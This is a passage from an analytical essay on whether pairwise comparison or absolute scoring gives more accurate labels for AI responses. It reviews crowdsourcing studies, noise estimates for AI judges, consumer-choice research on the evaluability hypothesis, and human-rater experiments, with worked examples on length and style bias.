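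*Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (Kelly et al., 2022) argues that supporters of the method in education treat the psychology behind it superficially. It also rejects the idea that the method is "intrinsically valid" because experts do the judging. Researchers who favor the method replied on a Loughborough University blog and largely agreed that this would be a weak basis for reform. High reliability isn't enough either, since it only means that another group of judges would produce a similar order. Testing whether the order is right requires tasks with known answers.

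### Distances, piano notes and spelling mistakes

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 participants, randomly assigned to one of two versions. In one experiment, some workers estimated the distances between 16 pairs of American cities, while others saw two pairs at a time and picked the pair whose cities were farther apart. The researchers then converted the estimates into choices by comparing each worker's estimates for consecutive questions, counting a tie as half an error.

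| Task | Wrong, direct comparison | Wrong, choices derived from estimates | Median time, comparing | Median time, estimating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitches of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |

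The other two tasks, rating product taglines and search results, had no right answers, so the researchers measured how often workers disagreed. Workers who compared items disagreed slightly less often than workers who scored them (29% against 31% for taglines, and 22% against 27% for search results). The times are for whole tasks, and since each comparison involves two items, workers who compared may have had fewer answers to give.

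These results indicate that people don't compare two things by estimating each one and subtracting. Someone with no idea how many miles separate New York from Chicago may still be sure that Los Angeles is farther from New York. The results therefore contradict an argument from information theory, which holds that scores contain everything comparisons do and more because anyone can turn two scores into a choice but nobody can recover the scores from the choice.

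Differences in how workers use numbers can't explain much of the gap, because each derived choice uses two estimates from the same worker. A habit of guessing high would affect both estimates and largely cancel out. The experiments therefore support the claim that one person judges differences more precisely than amounts. The advantage was much smaller for spelling mistakes, perhaps because a worker has to count them in both paragraphs before comparing. Checking a fact, such as whether the Thirty Years' War ended in 1648, seems closer to counting than to judging which circle is larger, so comparison may also help less with factual correctness.

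Lower error per label doesn't always make comparison the better choice, because a single comparison reveals less than a number does. Shah and colleagues examined this trade-off mathematically. Suppose a researcher spreads $n$ labels evenly over $d$ items and uses the best available method to estimate each item's quality. If a score has noise $\sigma_c$, the average squared error in the worst case is

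$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}.$$

For comparisons, they prove that with enough labels the corresponding error lies between

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n},$$

where $\kappa$ is at most 0.25 and becomes smaller as the range of quality grows relative to the noise. Both errors shrink at the same rate as labels accumulate, so the better format depends on the noise and not on the size of the project. Comparison wins if $\sigma_o$ is far enough below $\sigma_c$. The formula doesn't show how far is enough, since the two limits differ by a factor of at least 400,000. Shah and colleagues' practical advice is to try both formats on a few items with known answers.

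They also tested how well five workers' labels recovered the true values in three of the tasks. For city distances, the squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with estimates. For spelling, the error was slightly lower with estimates (0.350 against 0.358), but the difference was tiny compared with the variation between groups of five. Even for spelling, comparisons put the paragraphs in a better order, with a rank correlation of 0.28 against 0.13, where 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relation. So scoring is most likely to be the better choice when it is about as precise as comparison and the researcher needs amounts, not just an order.

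A later experiment is closer to grading AI responses because it used written answers. In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets* (2023), crowdworkers judging students' short answers were right 73% of the time when they put each answer in a category and 86% when they compared the same answers. The gain is large, although the percentages aren't strictly comparable, because a worker who guesses gets half of two-way choices right but may do worse with several categories.

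Presentation never favored the wrong answer in Shah and colleagues' five tasks with known answers. Raters judged items such as circles and distances, which had no confident tone or misleading wording to make a wrong answer seem right.

### Judging without a shared standard

The other claim, that raters use scales differently, is easiest to see with pass-fail labels. Suppose one photograph shows a person smiling broadly, a second shows a person not smiling, and a third shows an expression in between. Raters asked whether each person is smiling will disagree about the third photograph because they have different thresholds for what counts as a smile. They don't need a threshold to say who is smiling more in any two of the photographs.

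*Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) models this idea in a computer simulation with 512 items, such as online comments that might be toxic, and 100 raters, each with a personal threshold for calling a comment toxic. In one format, three raters vote yes or no on each item and the majority decides the label. In the other, raters compare random pairs of items and an Elo system turns the results into ratings.

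The more the raters' thresholds varied, the better comparison did relative to voting. When raters differed in how toxic each comment seemed, the two formats were about equally accurate for the same number of judgments, and comparison was more accurate only with more judgments. This is what the argument implies, since comparison removes the threshold but not disagreement about the comments themselves.

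The accuracy results come entirely from simulated raters, and one assumption in the simulation helps comparison. The simulation counted a comment as truly toxic if it was more toxic than average. An Elo system that starts every item at zero keeps the average score at zero, so comparison had the right cut-off without having to estimate it. If nine in ten answers about the Thirty Years' War were wrong, the average answer would be wrong too, and the same procedure would label many wrong answers as correct.

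Narimanzadeh and colleagues collected 1,640 comparisons from people, who judged which of two Twitter conversations about climate change showed more disagreement. They used these to study how many comparisons are needed to reach a given accuracy, and found that the number grew roughly in proportion to $N \log N$ for $N$ items, much more slowly than the number of possible pairs. They did not collect yes-or-no labels from people to compare with these judgments.

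In *To Rate or Not To Rate*, Wolfert et al. (2021) tested both formats by showing 100 participants videos of a computer-generated character gesturing as it spoke. Each participant judged ten pairs in both formats, choosing the more human-like video in each pair and scoring each video from 1 to 5. Comparing a pair took about 25 seconds, and scoring both videos took about 31. Participants could play the two videos at once only when comparing, which may account for some of the difference.

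Comparison also produced more consistent results. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of the participants' averaged answers was 0.77 for comparison and 0.62 for scoring. But both formats detected the larger of two differences in quality between gesture models, and the researchers found no strong reason to prefer either format. Gestures have no correct answer, so the study can't show whether the more consistent labels were more accurate.

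### Noise estimates for AI judges

Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, measured the advantage of comparison for an AI judge. They had experts grade 1,086 pieces of creative writing from 1 to 5, then asked Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, to score the pieces and to compare pairs of them. In units of one expert grade, they estimated the noise at 35.65 for rankings based on scores and 7.85 for direct comparisons, and concluded that comparison reduces noise by a factor of 4.5. The paper promotes a training method based on comparisons, so its authors had an interest in this result.

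Despite the factor of 4.5 difference in noise, the judge went only from almost useless to slightly useful. A noise of 7.85 is almost twice the length of the whole 1–5 scale, and when two pieces were one grade apart, the judge chose the better one only 55.1% of the time. Under Thurstone's formula, a noise of 35.65 would give about 51%.

The scoring figure is also fragile, because Zhao and colleagues calculated it by dividing the scatter in the scores by a very small slope. When the experts' grade rose by a full point, the judge's score rose by only 0.028 points on average, so a small change in that slope would greatly change the figure. The comparisons also did not behave as Thurstone's law predicts. Accuracy rose to about 64% for gaps of two and three grades, but fell to 56.2% for a gap of four. The estimated noise at that gap was 25.53, based on only 53 pairs.

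An older result on essays is similar. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B marked essays by learners of English. On a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its marks reached 0.021 when it scored essays singly and 0.633 when researchers derived the marks from comparisons. Here too the model's scores contained almost no information, so comparison was measured against a weak baseline.

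Results for a stronger judge fit the law better. Landesberg found that when GPT-5 scored two responses separately and gave them the same score, its comparison of the two was right 66.3% of the time for small gaps in quality and 94.1% for large ones. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, calls pairwise comparison the strongest challenge to rubrics for ranking answers, but notes that AI judges making comparisons favor longer answers and answers in certain positions.

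### How much of the gain comes from using the same rater

In a comparison, one person always judges both responses, whereas their scores usually come from different people. Some of the apparent advantage of comparison could therefore come from using the same rater. A worked example can separate this effect from the effect of comparing.

Suppose one answer is truly 0.5 points better than another. Raters differ in strictness, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each score also has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If two different raters score the two answers, the difference between their scores includes two offsets and two errors, so its standard deviation is

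$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 1.58.$$

The better answer gets the higher score with probability $\Phi(0.5/1.58)$, or about 62%. If one rater scores both answers, the offset cancels and only the two errors remain:

$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.71.$$

The probability rises to $\Phi(0.5/0.71)$, or about 76%, without any direct comparison. A developer can get this improvement by sending both responses to the same rater, if the rater's strictness stays constant. Direct comparison improves accuracy further only if its noise is below 0.71. Zhao and colleagues give the general condition that comparison noise must be less than $\sqrt{2}$ times the noise of a single score. If comparing halves the noise to 0.35, the better response wins about 92% of the time.

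Now suppose every rater gives the worse answer 0.8 extra points because it is longer and more confident. It then seems 0.3 points better than the other answer. The table also gives the chance that two labels, collected independently in the same way, favor the same answer. If each label is right with probability $p$, that chance is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$.

| Source of the label | Right, no bonus | Two labels agree, no bonus | Right, with bonus | Two labels agree, with bonus |
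|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from two raters | 62% | 53% | 42% | 51% |
| Two scores from one rater | 76% | 64% | 34% | 55% |
| Direct comparison with half the noise | 92% | 86% | 20% | 68% |

With less noise, the rater more reliably picks the answer that seems better, which produces more right answers without the bonus and more wrong ones with it. The bonus is 0.8 points in every row, so comparison hasn't given presentation extra weight. GPT-3.5 Turbo's results on Jeong and colleagues' misleading pairs follow the same pattern.

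If the bonus is smaller than the true gap in quality, reducing noise again makes labels more accurate. With a bonus of 0.4 points, the better answer still seems 0.1 points better, and the three methods are right 53%, 56% and 61% of the time. The case for comparison is therefore strongest where differences in quality are usually larger than the bonus raters give for style. If comparing also increased that bonus, as its critics claim, the bonus would exceed the difference in quality in more pairs.

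### Why agreement is no proof of accuracy

In the last two columns of the table, agreement rises from 51% to 68% while accuracy falls from 42% to 20%. Someone who saw only the agreement figures would choose the least accurate method. Raters can agree because they all see which answer is right or because they all like the same irrelevant feature, and the level of agreement doesn't show which. Either could explain the higher reliability of comparison in the gesture study.

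The effect of a bias on pooled labels depends on whether raters share it. If some raters like confident prose and others dislike it equally, their tastes cancel when a developer pools many labels. In Narimanzadeh and colleagues' model, a feature that raters weigh differently but neutrally on average only adds error, while one that most raters hold against an item biases the result. When they simulated a shared bias of this kind, it remained in both formats but was larger with majority voting than with comparison.

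Some comparative judgment systems save effort by choosing each new pair based on earlier results. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) cites a warning from the assessment researcher Tom Bramley that this procedure artificially inflates reliability scores.

*Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* (2022) describes a 2009 experiment in which Bramley also tested school examiners for shared biases. He prepared pairs of chemistry scripts that differed in a single feature and had examiners rank them among other scripts. The quality of the written English made little difference. Scripts with blanks ranked lower than scripts with wrong answers in the same places, by the equivalent of about two marks, but the effect was not statistically significant. *How do judges in comparative judgement exercises make their judgements* reports a similar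 pattern from earlier pilot exercises, in which examiners used missing answers to tell scripts apart but seldom mentioned superficial features. What examiners say about their judgements may be incomplete, since they know which features they are supposed to ignore.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Fifty-one lawyers then either compared the results or scored them against expert rubrics. The lawyers favored the version intended to be better 66.9% of the time when comparing and 54.2% when scoring. The median judgment took 1.9 minutes for comparison and 4.7 for scoring. After the researchers pooled the lawyers' judgments, the rank correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for comparison and 0.15 for scoring.

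However, the better version was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. The researchers therefore had Claude write new versions of the weaker work that were longer than the excellent version, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs. The share of choices favoring the excellent version fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Some of this drop may be legitimate, because a longer legal analysis can cover more. The test also doesn't show that comparison is more sensitive to length than scoring, since the lawyers didn't score the new versions against the rubrics.

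Pooling the lawyers' choices would make such a preference look more certain, whatever its cause. If each lawyer independently had a 43.7% chance of choosing the excellent version, a majority of 101 lawyers would choose it only about 10% of the time.

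## The view that the effect depends on which qualities can be judged alone

Psychologists who study consumer choice have found that people often value one option more when they see each alone, but the other more when they see both together. The main explanation is that people need a comparison to judge some qualities but not others. If this also holds for AI responses, the effect of comparison depends on which qualities a rater can judge alone. It could give correctness more weight for one rater and length more weight for another.

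### Dictionaries and CD players

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary with $10 to $50 to spend. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, while students who saw only one offered more, on average, if it was the one that looked like new. The gap between the separate prices was not statistically significant (p = 0.1), but the reversal between the two conditions was (p < 0.001).

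A torn cover is plainly bad, but few people know how many entries a good dictionary has. *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, explains that the number therefore "fades into the background" when someone sees one dictionary alone. 20,000 entries looks like a lot next to a dictionary with half as many. Under Hsee's *evaluability hypothesis*, which generalizes this explanation, seeing options together shifts influence from qualities that are easy to judge in isolation to qualities that are hard to judge that way.

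How easy a quality is to judge depends on what the judge knows. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999), 294 students rated a foreign applicant from 0 to 10 based on the applicant's score on an unfamiliar exam. Students with no information about the exam gave a score of 1,100 an average rating of 5.1 and a score of 1,400 an average of 5.8. Students who knew that these were the worst and best possible scores gave them average ratings of 3.0 and 8.3. Students who knew only the average score, 1,250, rated scores above it higher than scores below it, but rated scores on the same side of it similarly.

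The most direct test of the hypothesis varied what people knew and kept the options the same. In it, 202 students priced two CD players. One had 0.003% distortion and held 5 CDs, and the other had 0.01% distortion and held 20. All the students knew that less distortion meant better sound, but only some knew that distortion in CD players on the market usually ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%.

| Students knew the range | Students saw the players | Price for better sound | Price for more CDs |
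|---|---|---|---|
| No | together | $228 | $204 |
| No | separately | $212 | $256 |
| Yes | together | $222 | $186 |
| Yes | separately | $222 | $177 |

The player students preferred depended on whether they saw one or both, unless they were told the range. Students who were told it preferred the player with better sound in either case, so a single sentence of background information had the same effect on their preference as seeing the other player.

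Students named a price in every condition, so the reversal came from seeing the options together rather than from having to choose. If the result carries over to AI responses, scoring them side by side should change how much each quality counts, much as choosing between them does. But the task can also matter, as in an experiment Hsee and colleagues describe in which everyone saw the same microwave ovens together. People who had to choose one favored cheap models such as a $139 Goldstar, while people who rated how likely they were to buy each one favored models such as a $179 Panasonic.

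### Ice cream and broken saucers

A shopper might reasonably prefer a smaller dictionary in good condition. *Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998) therefore tested pairs in which one option was simply better. One vendor put 8 ounces of ice cream in a 10-ounce cup, and another put 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup, so it overflowed. In another experiment, one dinnerware set had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24, plus 7 more intact pieces and 9 broken ones.

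| Option | Price when seen separately | Price when seen together |
|---|---|---|
| 8 oz of ice cream, underfilled cup | $1.66 | $1.85 |
| 7 oz of ice cream, overfilled cup | $2.26 | $1.56 |
| 31 intact pieces and 9 broken | $23.25 | $32.03 |
| 24 intact pieces | $32.69 | $29.70 |

When people saw only one of the two options, they paid more for the one that contained less, because they couldn't tell that the other contained more. People who saw both ranked them correctly.

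Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated these experiments with 403 participants. They found the mistake in separate evaluation again, with effects of 0.32 standard deviations for ice cream and 0.76 for dinnerware. The correction in joint evaluation was 0.33 for ice cream but only 0.09 for dinnerware, which is compatible with no effect. The evidence that people misjudge isolated options is therefore stronger than the evidence that seeing a second option corrects them.

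### Differences that look larger side by side

Comparison can also make a difference seem more important than it would be to someone who saw only one option. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, asked 249 students to imagine that they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. Some students considered four possible sales figures together and predicted how happy each would make them, on a scale from 1 to 9. Other students considered only one figure. The predictions for the three successful outcomes were:

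| Copies sold | Happiness, figures seen together | Happiness, one figure seen |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who saw all the figures expected large differences in happiness between 80, 160 and 240 sales, but students who saw only one figure were about equally happy with any of those three amounts. Hsee and Zhang argue that people who see a value in isolation can usually tell whether it is good or bad, but not how good or how bad. Comparison therefore exaggerates differences of degree, such as the difference between 80 and 160 sales, but not differences between good and bad, such as the difference between no sales and 80.

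In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (2021), Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of the original studies with 824 participants. The poetry result replicated, but the result of the other study, in which participants copied and pasted positive or negative words, did not. The researchers describe their overall support for distinction bias as mixed.

If the bias applies to AI responses, it should affect length more than correctness, at least for raters who know the answer. This is because a 300-word response differs from a 200-word one only in degree, whereas a right date is good and a wrong one is bad.

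### Choosing candidates by gender or by past scores

In Jeong and colleagues' thought experiment, comparing Alice and Bob leads an interviewer to hire the more fluent candidate. Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2012), in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, ran a real experiment on a similar decision and found that comparison made a superficial cue less influential.

In their experiment, students playing employers each chose someone to do a task and earned $1 for every correct answer that person gave in a second round. Employers saw a candidate's gender and first-round score, along with a few uninformative details, and knew that the average score was 10. They could also turn down the candidates and take a random person from the pool. All the candidates had scored 9 or 10. First-round scores predicted second-round scores, but gender did not.

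In the arithmetic task, 65% of the employers who saw only a man with a score of 9 chose him, but 44% of those who saw only a woman with a score of 10 chose her. When employers saw both candidates, 3% chose the man and 57% chose the woman. The percentages aren't directly comparable across conditions, because employers who saw two candidates had three options instead of two. But the extra option can't explain why the woman was chosen more often and the man almost never. In a word-search task, scores affected decisions in both conditions, and the preference did not reverse.

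A follow-up experiment tested whether employers simply disliked hiring women for arithmetic. This time employers saw each candidate's second-round score, which would determine the employer's pay, and they chose men and women about equally often, even when judging candidates one at a time. Employers had apparently used gender to predict performance, and stopped once they knew the performance itself. Raters might likewise use a confident tone to guess whether an answer is right, and ignore it if they can see the answer is wrong.

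Employers in this experiment could read each candidate's past performance as a number, whereas an interviewer in the story of Alice and Bob has to infer technical skill from a conversation. AI responses don't come with a number for accuracy, so a rater is in the employers' position only if the rater can find out which answer is right.

### From consumer goods to AI responses

None of these experiments involved AI responses. Applying the evaluability hypothesis to them takes four premises, some better supported than others.

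1. *Seeing options together gives more weight to qualities that are hard to judge alone, relative to qualities that are easy.* The CD-player experiment supports this directly for consumer goods.
2. *Whether correctness is hard to judge alone depends on the rater.* The exam experiment supports the general point that knowledge matters, and it seems safe to extend it to facts.
3. *A second answer makes correctness easier to judge only if it disagrees with the first and the rater can settle the disagreement.* This is plausible, but the consumer experiments don't test it.
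4. *Length is hard to judge alone and obvious side by side, while a confident tone is persuasive even alone.* This is the weakest premise.

Together they imply that comparison gives correctness more weight when it exposes a disagreement the rater can resolve. When the rater can't, comparison instead gives more weight to visible differences, and more to length than to tone.

The weights from the scoring and choice equations make the condition exact. Let $g_q = \alpha/a$ be the factor by which the weight on correctness changes between scoring and comparison, and let $g_p = \beta/b$ be the same factor for presentation. Then

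$$\frac{\beta}{\alpha} = \frac{b}{a}\cdot\frac{g_p}{g_q}.$$

Both factors include the same conversion from points to choice probabilities, so the conversion cancels. Pairwise comparison is more sensitive to presentation when $g_p$ is larger than $g_q$, and less sensitive when $g_p$ is smaller. The evaluability hypothesis is a claim about what determines $g_p$ and $g_q$.

The fourth premise may not always hold. A rater who has read hundreds of responses knows roughly how long they usually are, and can tell that a bare "1648" is short without seeing another answer. Hsee similarly argues that people in the ice cream trade would know what 8 ounces is worth and might not be misled by the cup. Comparison should therefore increase the influence of length most when raters are inexperienced or both responses are of ordinary length.

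The claim about tone has some indirect support. Lu and Hsee's (2018) review, *Joint evaluation versus single evaluation*, gives the example of people who favor a good-looking job candidate with little experience when they judge candidates separately, but a plain-looking one with more experience when they compare the two. A confident tone may work like good looks. But Tripathi and colleagues' AI judges reversed their comparisons about equally often for assertive and wordy rewrites, so those results show no special advantage for length.

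### Three raters and one date

Three raters might judge the two answers from the earlier example, the short one that correctly dates the Peace of Westphalia to 1648 and the long, confident one that ends by giving the date as 1658. The first rater knows the date, the second doesn't but can look it up, and the third doesn't and has no way to check.

Suppose the correct date adds 3 points to an answer's score if the rater recognizes it. A confident tone adds 1 point in either format, and extra length adds half a point when the rater sees one answer and a full point when the rater sees both. A rater who can look up the date does so 30% of the time for an isolated answer, but 90% of the time when two answers disagree. These numbers are invented but consistent with the four premises.

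| Rater | Average lead of the right answer, seen separately | Average lead, seen together | Presentation weight ÷ correctness weight, separately | The same, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the date | +1.5 | +1.0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Can look it up | −0.6 | +0.7 | 1.67 | 0.74 |
| Can do neither | −1.5 | −2.0 | no weight on correctness | no weight on correctness |

The rater who knows the date favors the right answer in both formats, but by less in a comparison. This rater could already judge correctness perfectly, so comparison only increases the effect of length. If the error were minor and worth 1.8 points instead of 3, the better answer would lead by 0.3 points when the answers are seen separately and trail by 0.2 when they are seen together. Comparison could still produce more accurate labels for this rater if it also reduced noise, as its defenders claim.

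The rater who can look up the date benefits most from comparison. A confident "1658" gives little reason for doubt on its own, but a second answer that says "1648" gives the rater a reason to check. Because the benefit comes from checking, a developer can get it without a comparison. If instructions made this rater check 90% of isolated answers, the right answer would lead by 1.2 points in separate scoring, more than the 0.7 from comparison. Giving raters a reference answer should also work, much as giving the range of distortion did for the CD players.

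Comparing two answers prompts the rater to check a fact only if the answers disagree about it. If both give the date as 1658, the rater has no new reason to doubt it and may find the agreement reassuring. If one says 1658 and the other 1638, the rater may look up the date and find that both are wrong, but cannot record this in a forced choice.

For the rater who can do neither, comparison makes length count for more and doesn't help with correctness. Disagreement between the answers still shows that at least one confident or plausible answer must be wrong, whereas the same rater might have passed both in separate scoring. A sensible rater might then trust a confident tone less, contrary to the assumption in the table that tone counts equally in both formats. A developer would need to offer a "can't tell" option to make use of this doubt, since a forced choice turns it into a vote for one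 of the answers.

Researchers could test this account by giving the same pairs to raters with and without the relevant knowledge, and varying whether they can look things up. If the account is right, the advantage of comparison on decidable pairs should be largest for raters who can check answers but usually don't, and it should shrink when every rater has a reference answer.

### Sunstein's case against trusting either mode

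In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that neither seeing options alone nor seeing them together is reliable in general. He accepts that people who see one option often ignore an important quality because they can't assess it. But people who see two may give too much weight to a quality that will hardly affect their later experience, or to one that the particular contrast exaggerates. He adds that people can be manipulated in both cases, for different reasons. For example, a bookseller could hide a dictionary's low number of entries by showing it alone, or make a mediocre dictionary look thorough by placing it next to a worse one. Similarly, a developer could make a model look better by comparing it only with a terse rival.

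Sunstein concludes that the right approach depends on the goal, such as making consumers better off or preventing discrimination. He thinks a "global" evaluation, which considers far more than the two options at hand, would often be best but is seldom feasible.

One reply is that joint evaluation must be better because it provides more information. Bohnet and colleagues' experiment is good evidence for this reply. Across both tasks, about 51% of employers picked the weaker candidate in separate evaluation, compared with 8% in joint evaluation. Sunstein considers the reply far too simple. With AI responses, for example, seeing a second response also provides information about relative length, which a rater may then overuse.

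Another reply is that a reversal may not be a mistake. In *Rational Choice in Context*, a general discussion of rational choice, Sher, McKenzie and colleagues (2022) point out that inconsistent responses reveal an error only if people have the same information in each context, and they dispute that assumption. A shopper who learns from one dictionary what others contain has good reason to change the price they would pay. But a reasonable judgment can still be inaccurate, as when a rater, given what they know, reasonably accepts a plausible but incorrect "1658".

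In his 1998 paper, Hsee argues that joint evaluation is often better for identifying objective quality, while separate evaluation is often better for predicting how people will experience something. He imagines a novelist who shows a critic two versions of a book. The critic may prefer one, but readers will see only the published version, and they might have enjoyed the other more.

### Where shopping is a poor model for judging truth

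The novelist's problem applies only partly to AI responses. Users usually see one response, so separate scores may better predict how much they will like its style or length. But a user who reads only the long answer will still get the wrong date, even if they enjoy reading it. When the goal is correctness, the fact that users see one response at a time is therefore no reason to prefer separate scoring.

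Shoppers and raters also lack different kinds of knowledge. In the dictionary experiment, students knew the number of entries but not whether it was good, and seeing 20,000 next to 10,000 solved that problem. A rater knows that a correct answer is better than a wrong one but may not know whether the response is correct. If one response gives 1648 and another gives 1658, the rater learns that they conflict but still has to find out which, if either, is right. The third premise is therefore necessary, and the consumer experiments probably overstate how much comparison helps raters judge correctness.

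The experiments also used qualities where people agree on which direction is better, as the theory assumes. Everyone wants more entries and less distortion, but raters disagree about length. If a rater dislikes padding, seeing a shorter answer could make the long one look worse, so comparison would magnify a preference for brevity. The theory predicts that visible differences will matter more in a comparison, but not that the longer answer will always win.

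Finally, participants in most of the experiments named prices, whereas raters in pairwise comparison choose between answers. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* proposes that being asked for a price makes people think of outside standards, such as what similar goods cost, so the other options on display influence them less. Raters who pick the better of two answers are not prompted to think of such standards, so the rival answer could influence their choice more than the price experiments suggest.

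## What human raters do under each format

The clearest evidence that pairwise comparison increases the influence of style comes from AI judges, so the effect may not hold for people. One early study had people both score and compare the same AI responses, but it had no answer key. Other studies tested people in only one format.

### The same answers, scored and compared

In 2023, Bansal and colleagues collected ratings of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early model, and limited each response to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. Thirteen workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared 500 pairs of responses, and another thirteen scored the same 1,000 responses one at a time from 1 to 7. The researchers combined three workers' labels for each item, by majority vote for comparisons and by rounded average for scores, and then converted each pair's scores into a choice.

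| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: response 1 wins | Comparison: response 2 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Scores: response 1 wins | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Scores: response 2 wins | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave the same result for 40.6% of pairs (13.3% + 13.1% + 14.2%). Most of the disagreement on the other pairs, which the abstract calls significant, was milder than that suggests. In 45.0% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The scores favored one response and the comparisons the other in only 14.2% of pairs. When both formats produced a winner, they picked the same one about two times in three.

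The design affected how many ties each format produced. Raters who compared responses saw a tie button marked "Use Sparingly", and 30.9% of their pairs tied. Raters who scored responses had no such warning, because they didn't know which two scores the researchers would compare, and 40.8% of their pairs tied.

Rounding the averages also made some results arbitrary, since a single point from one of the three scorers could decide whether a pair had a winner. Reversals tended to involve responses that the scorers hardly distinguished. The average gap between the two scores was 1.28 points in reversed pairs, not much more than the one-point minimum for a winner, and 1.58 points in pairs where the formats agreed on a winner.

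### How much people disagree without a change of format

Nobody scored or compared the same items twice, so the study can't show how often labels would have changed under the same format. The 14.2% reversal rate could therefore come from the format, ordinary inconsistency or differences between the two groups of workers.

When Bansal and colleagues had people compare responses, one worker's choices matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side declared a tie. The same rule applied to the table above gives 63.1% agreement between scores and comparisons (40.6% plus half of 45.0%). By this measure, changing the format altered the labels about as much as asking a different person. Agreement was poor in both cases, since two unrelated sets of labels with the table's totals would reach about 56%.

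The format may still have had an effect, even though 62.7% and 63.1% nearly match. The table uses pooled labels from three people in each format, which should be steadier than one worker's labels. If the format made no difference, agreement in the table should probably have been somewhat higher than agreement between one worker and three others.

People often reverse their choices even when the format stays the same. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 choices between chatbot answers after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They favored the same answer 68% of the time, rising to 74% when they had first called it much better and falling to 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and one answer in each pair drew on the participant's own personal details, so the rate for factual answers may be quite different. Still, these reversals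 within one format make a modest number of reversals between formats less surprising.

Another test in Bansal and colleagues' appendix changed only the presentation. Raters saw two responses together but gave each its own score from 1 to 7. The winners differed from those based on scoring each response alone in 58% of 500 pairs, almost the same rate as for ordinary comparisons. Bansal and colleagues suggest that raters attend to different qualities when they see two responses. If so, seeing the other response matters more than having to choose, as in the CD-player experiment. But this test also lacks a baseline, and two rounds of scoring each response alone might have differed nearly as much. The appendix also doesn't specify whether people or the AI judge gave these scores.

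### Density, accuracy and length

The study found no sign that raters favored longer responses in either format. In pairwise comparisons, preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words. In scoring, responses rated 2 averaged about 45 words and those rated 7 about 48, with no steady rise in between. This is a weak test, because the 128-token limit left little room for long answers and the study didn't pad responses while keeping their substance the same. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that people may still prefer longer responses in other settings.

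The abstract makes the stronger claim that people rated denser responses higher in absolute scoring but preferred more accurate ones in pairwise comparison. The main text, however, describes a case with the opposite pattern, and the appendix gives the raters' explanations.

In that case, the model had to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about "PersonX" and "PersonY", using the word "peeling". One response briefly asked which of the two is better at peeling oranges. The other told a rambling story about an orange that gave away the answer. Neither contained a blank. Two of the three people who compared the responses chose the story, and one of those two called the shorter response "kind of boring in comparison". The people who scored the story by itself gave it 2, 1 and 2, and complained about its length and the rules it broke. The shorter response got 4, 4 and 5.

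In a second, similar case, the prompt asked what the video game series Age of Empires is and supplied a background text. One response summarized the text, and the other copied it word for word until it ran out of space. All three people who compared the responses preferred the copy because it had more detail. Scorers gave the copy an average of 4 and the summary an average of 5, and two of them objected that the copy only repeated the source.

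The appendix includes one other disagreement between the formats, in which no rater's explanation mentions density. So none of the three cases clearly supports the abstract, and two fit the view that raters give more weight to visible richness when comparing. But the researchers picked these examples from a set of 50 instructions and don't report how often either pattern occurred. The explanations show that people sometimes noticed broken rules when scoring that others overlooked when comparing, though they can't show that either format generally favors density or accuracy.

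The appendix also contains one pair of responses to a question with a checkable answer: who is Manchester United's all-time top scorer? One response correctly named Wayne Rooney, and the other invented a "Sir Ralph Chapman" with 414 goals. The correct response scored 7 and the invented one scored 1, and everyone who compared the two picked the correct one. One person said they had checked on Google. This error is too easy to check to show which format is better, but the example shows that people can identify a factual error in either format.

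### When the evaluation format matches the training format

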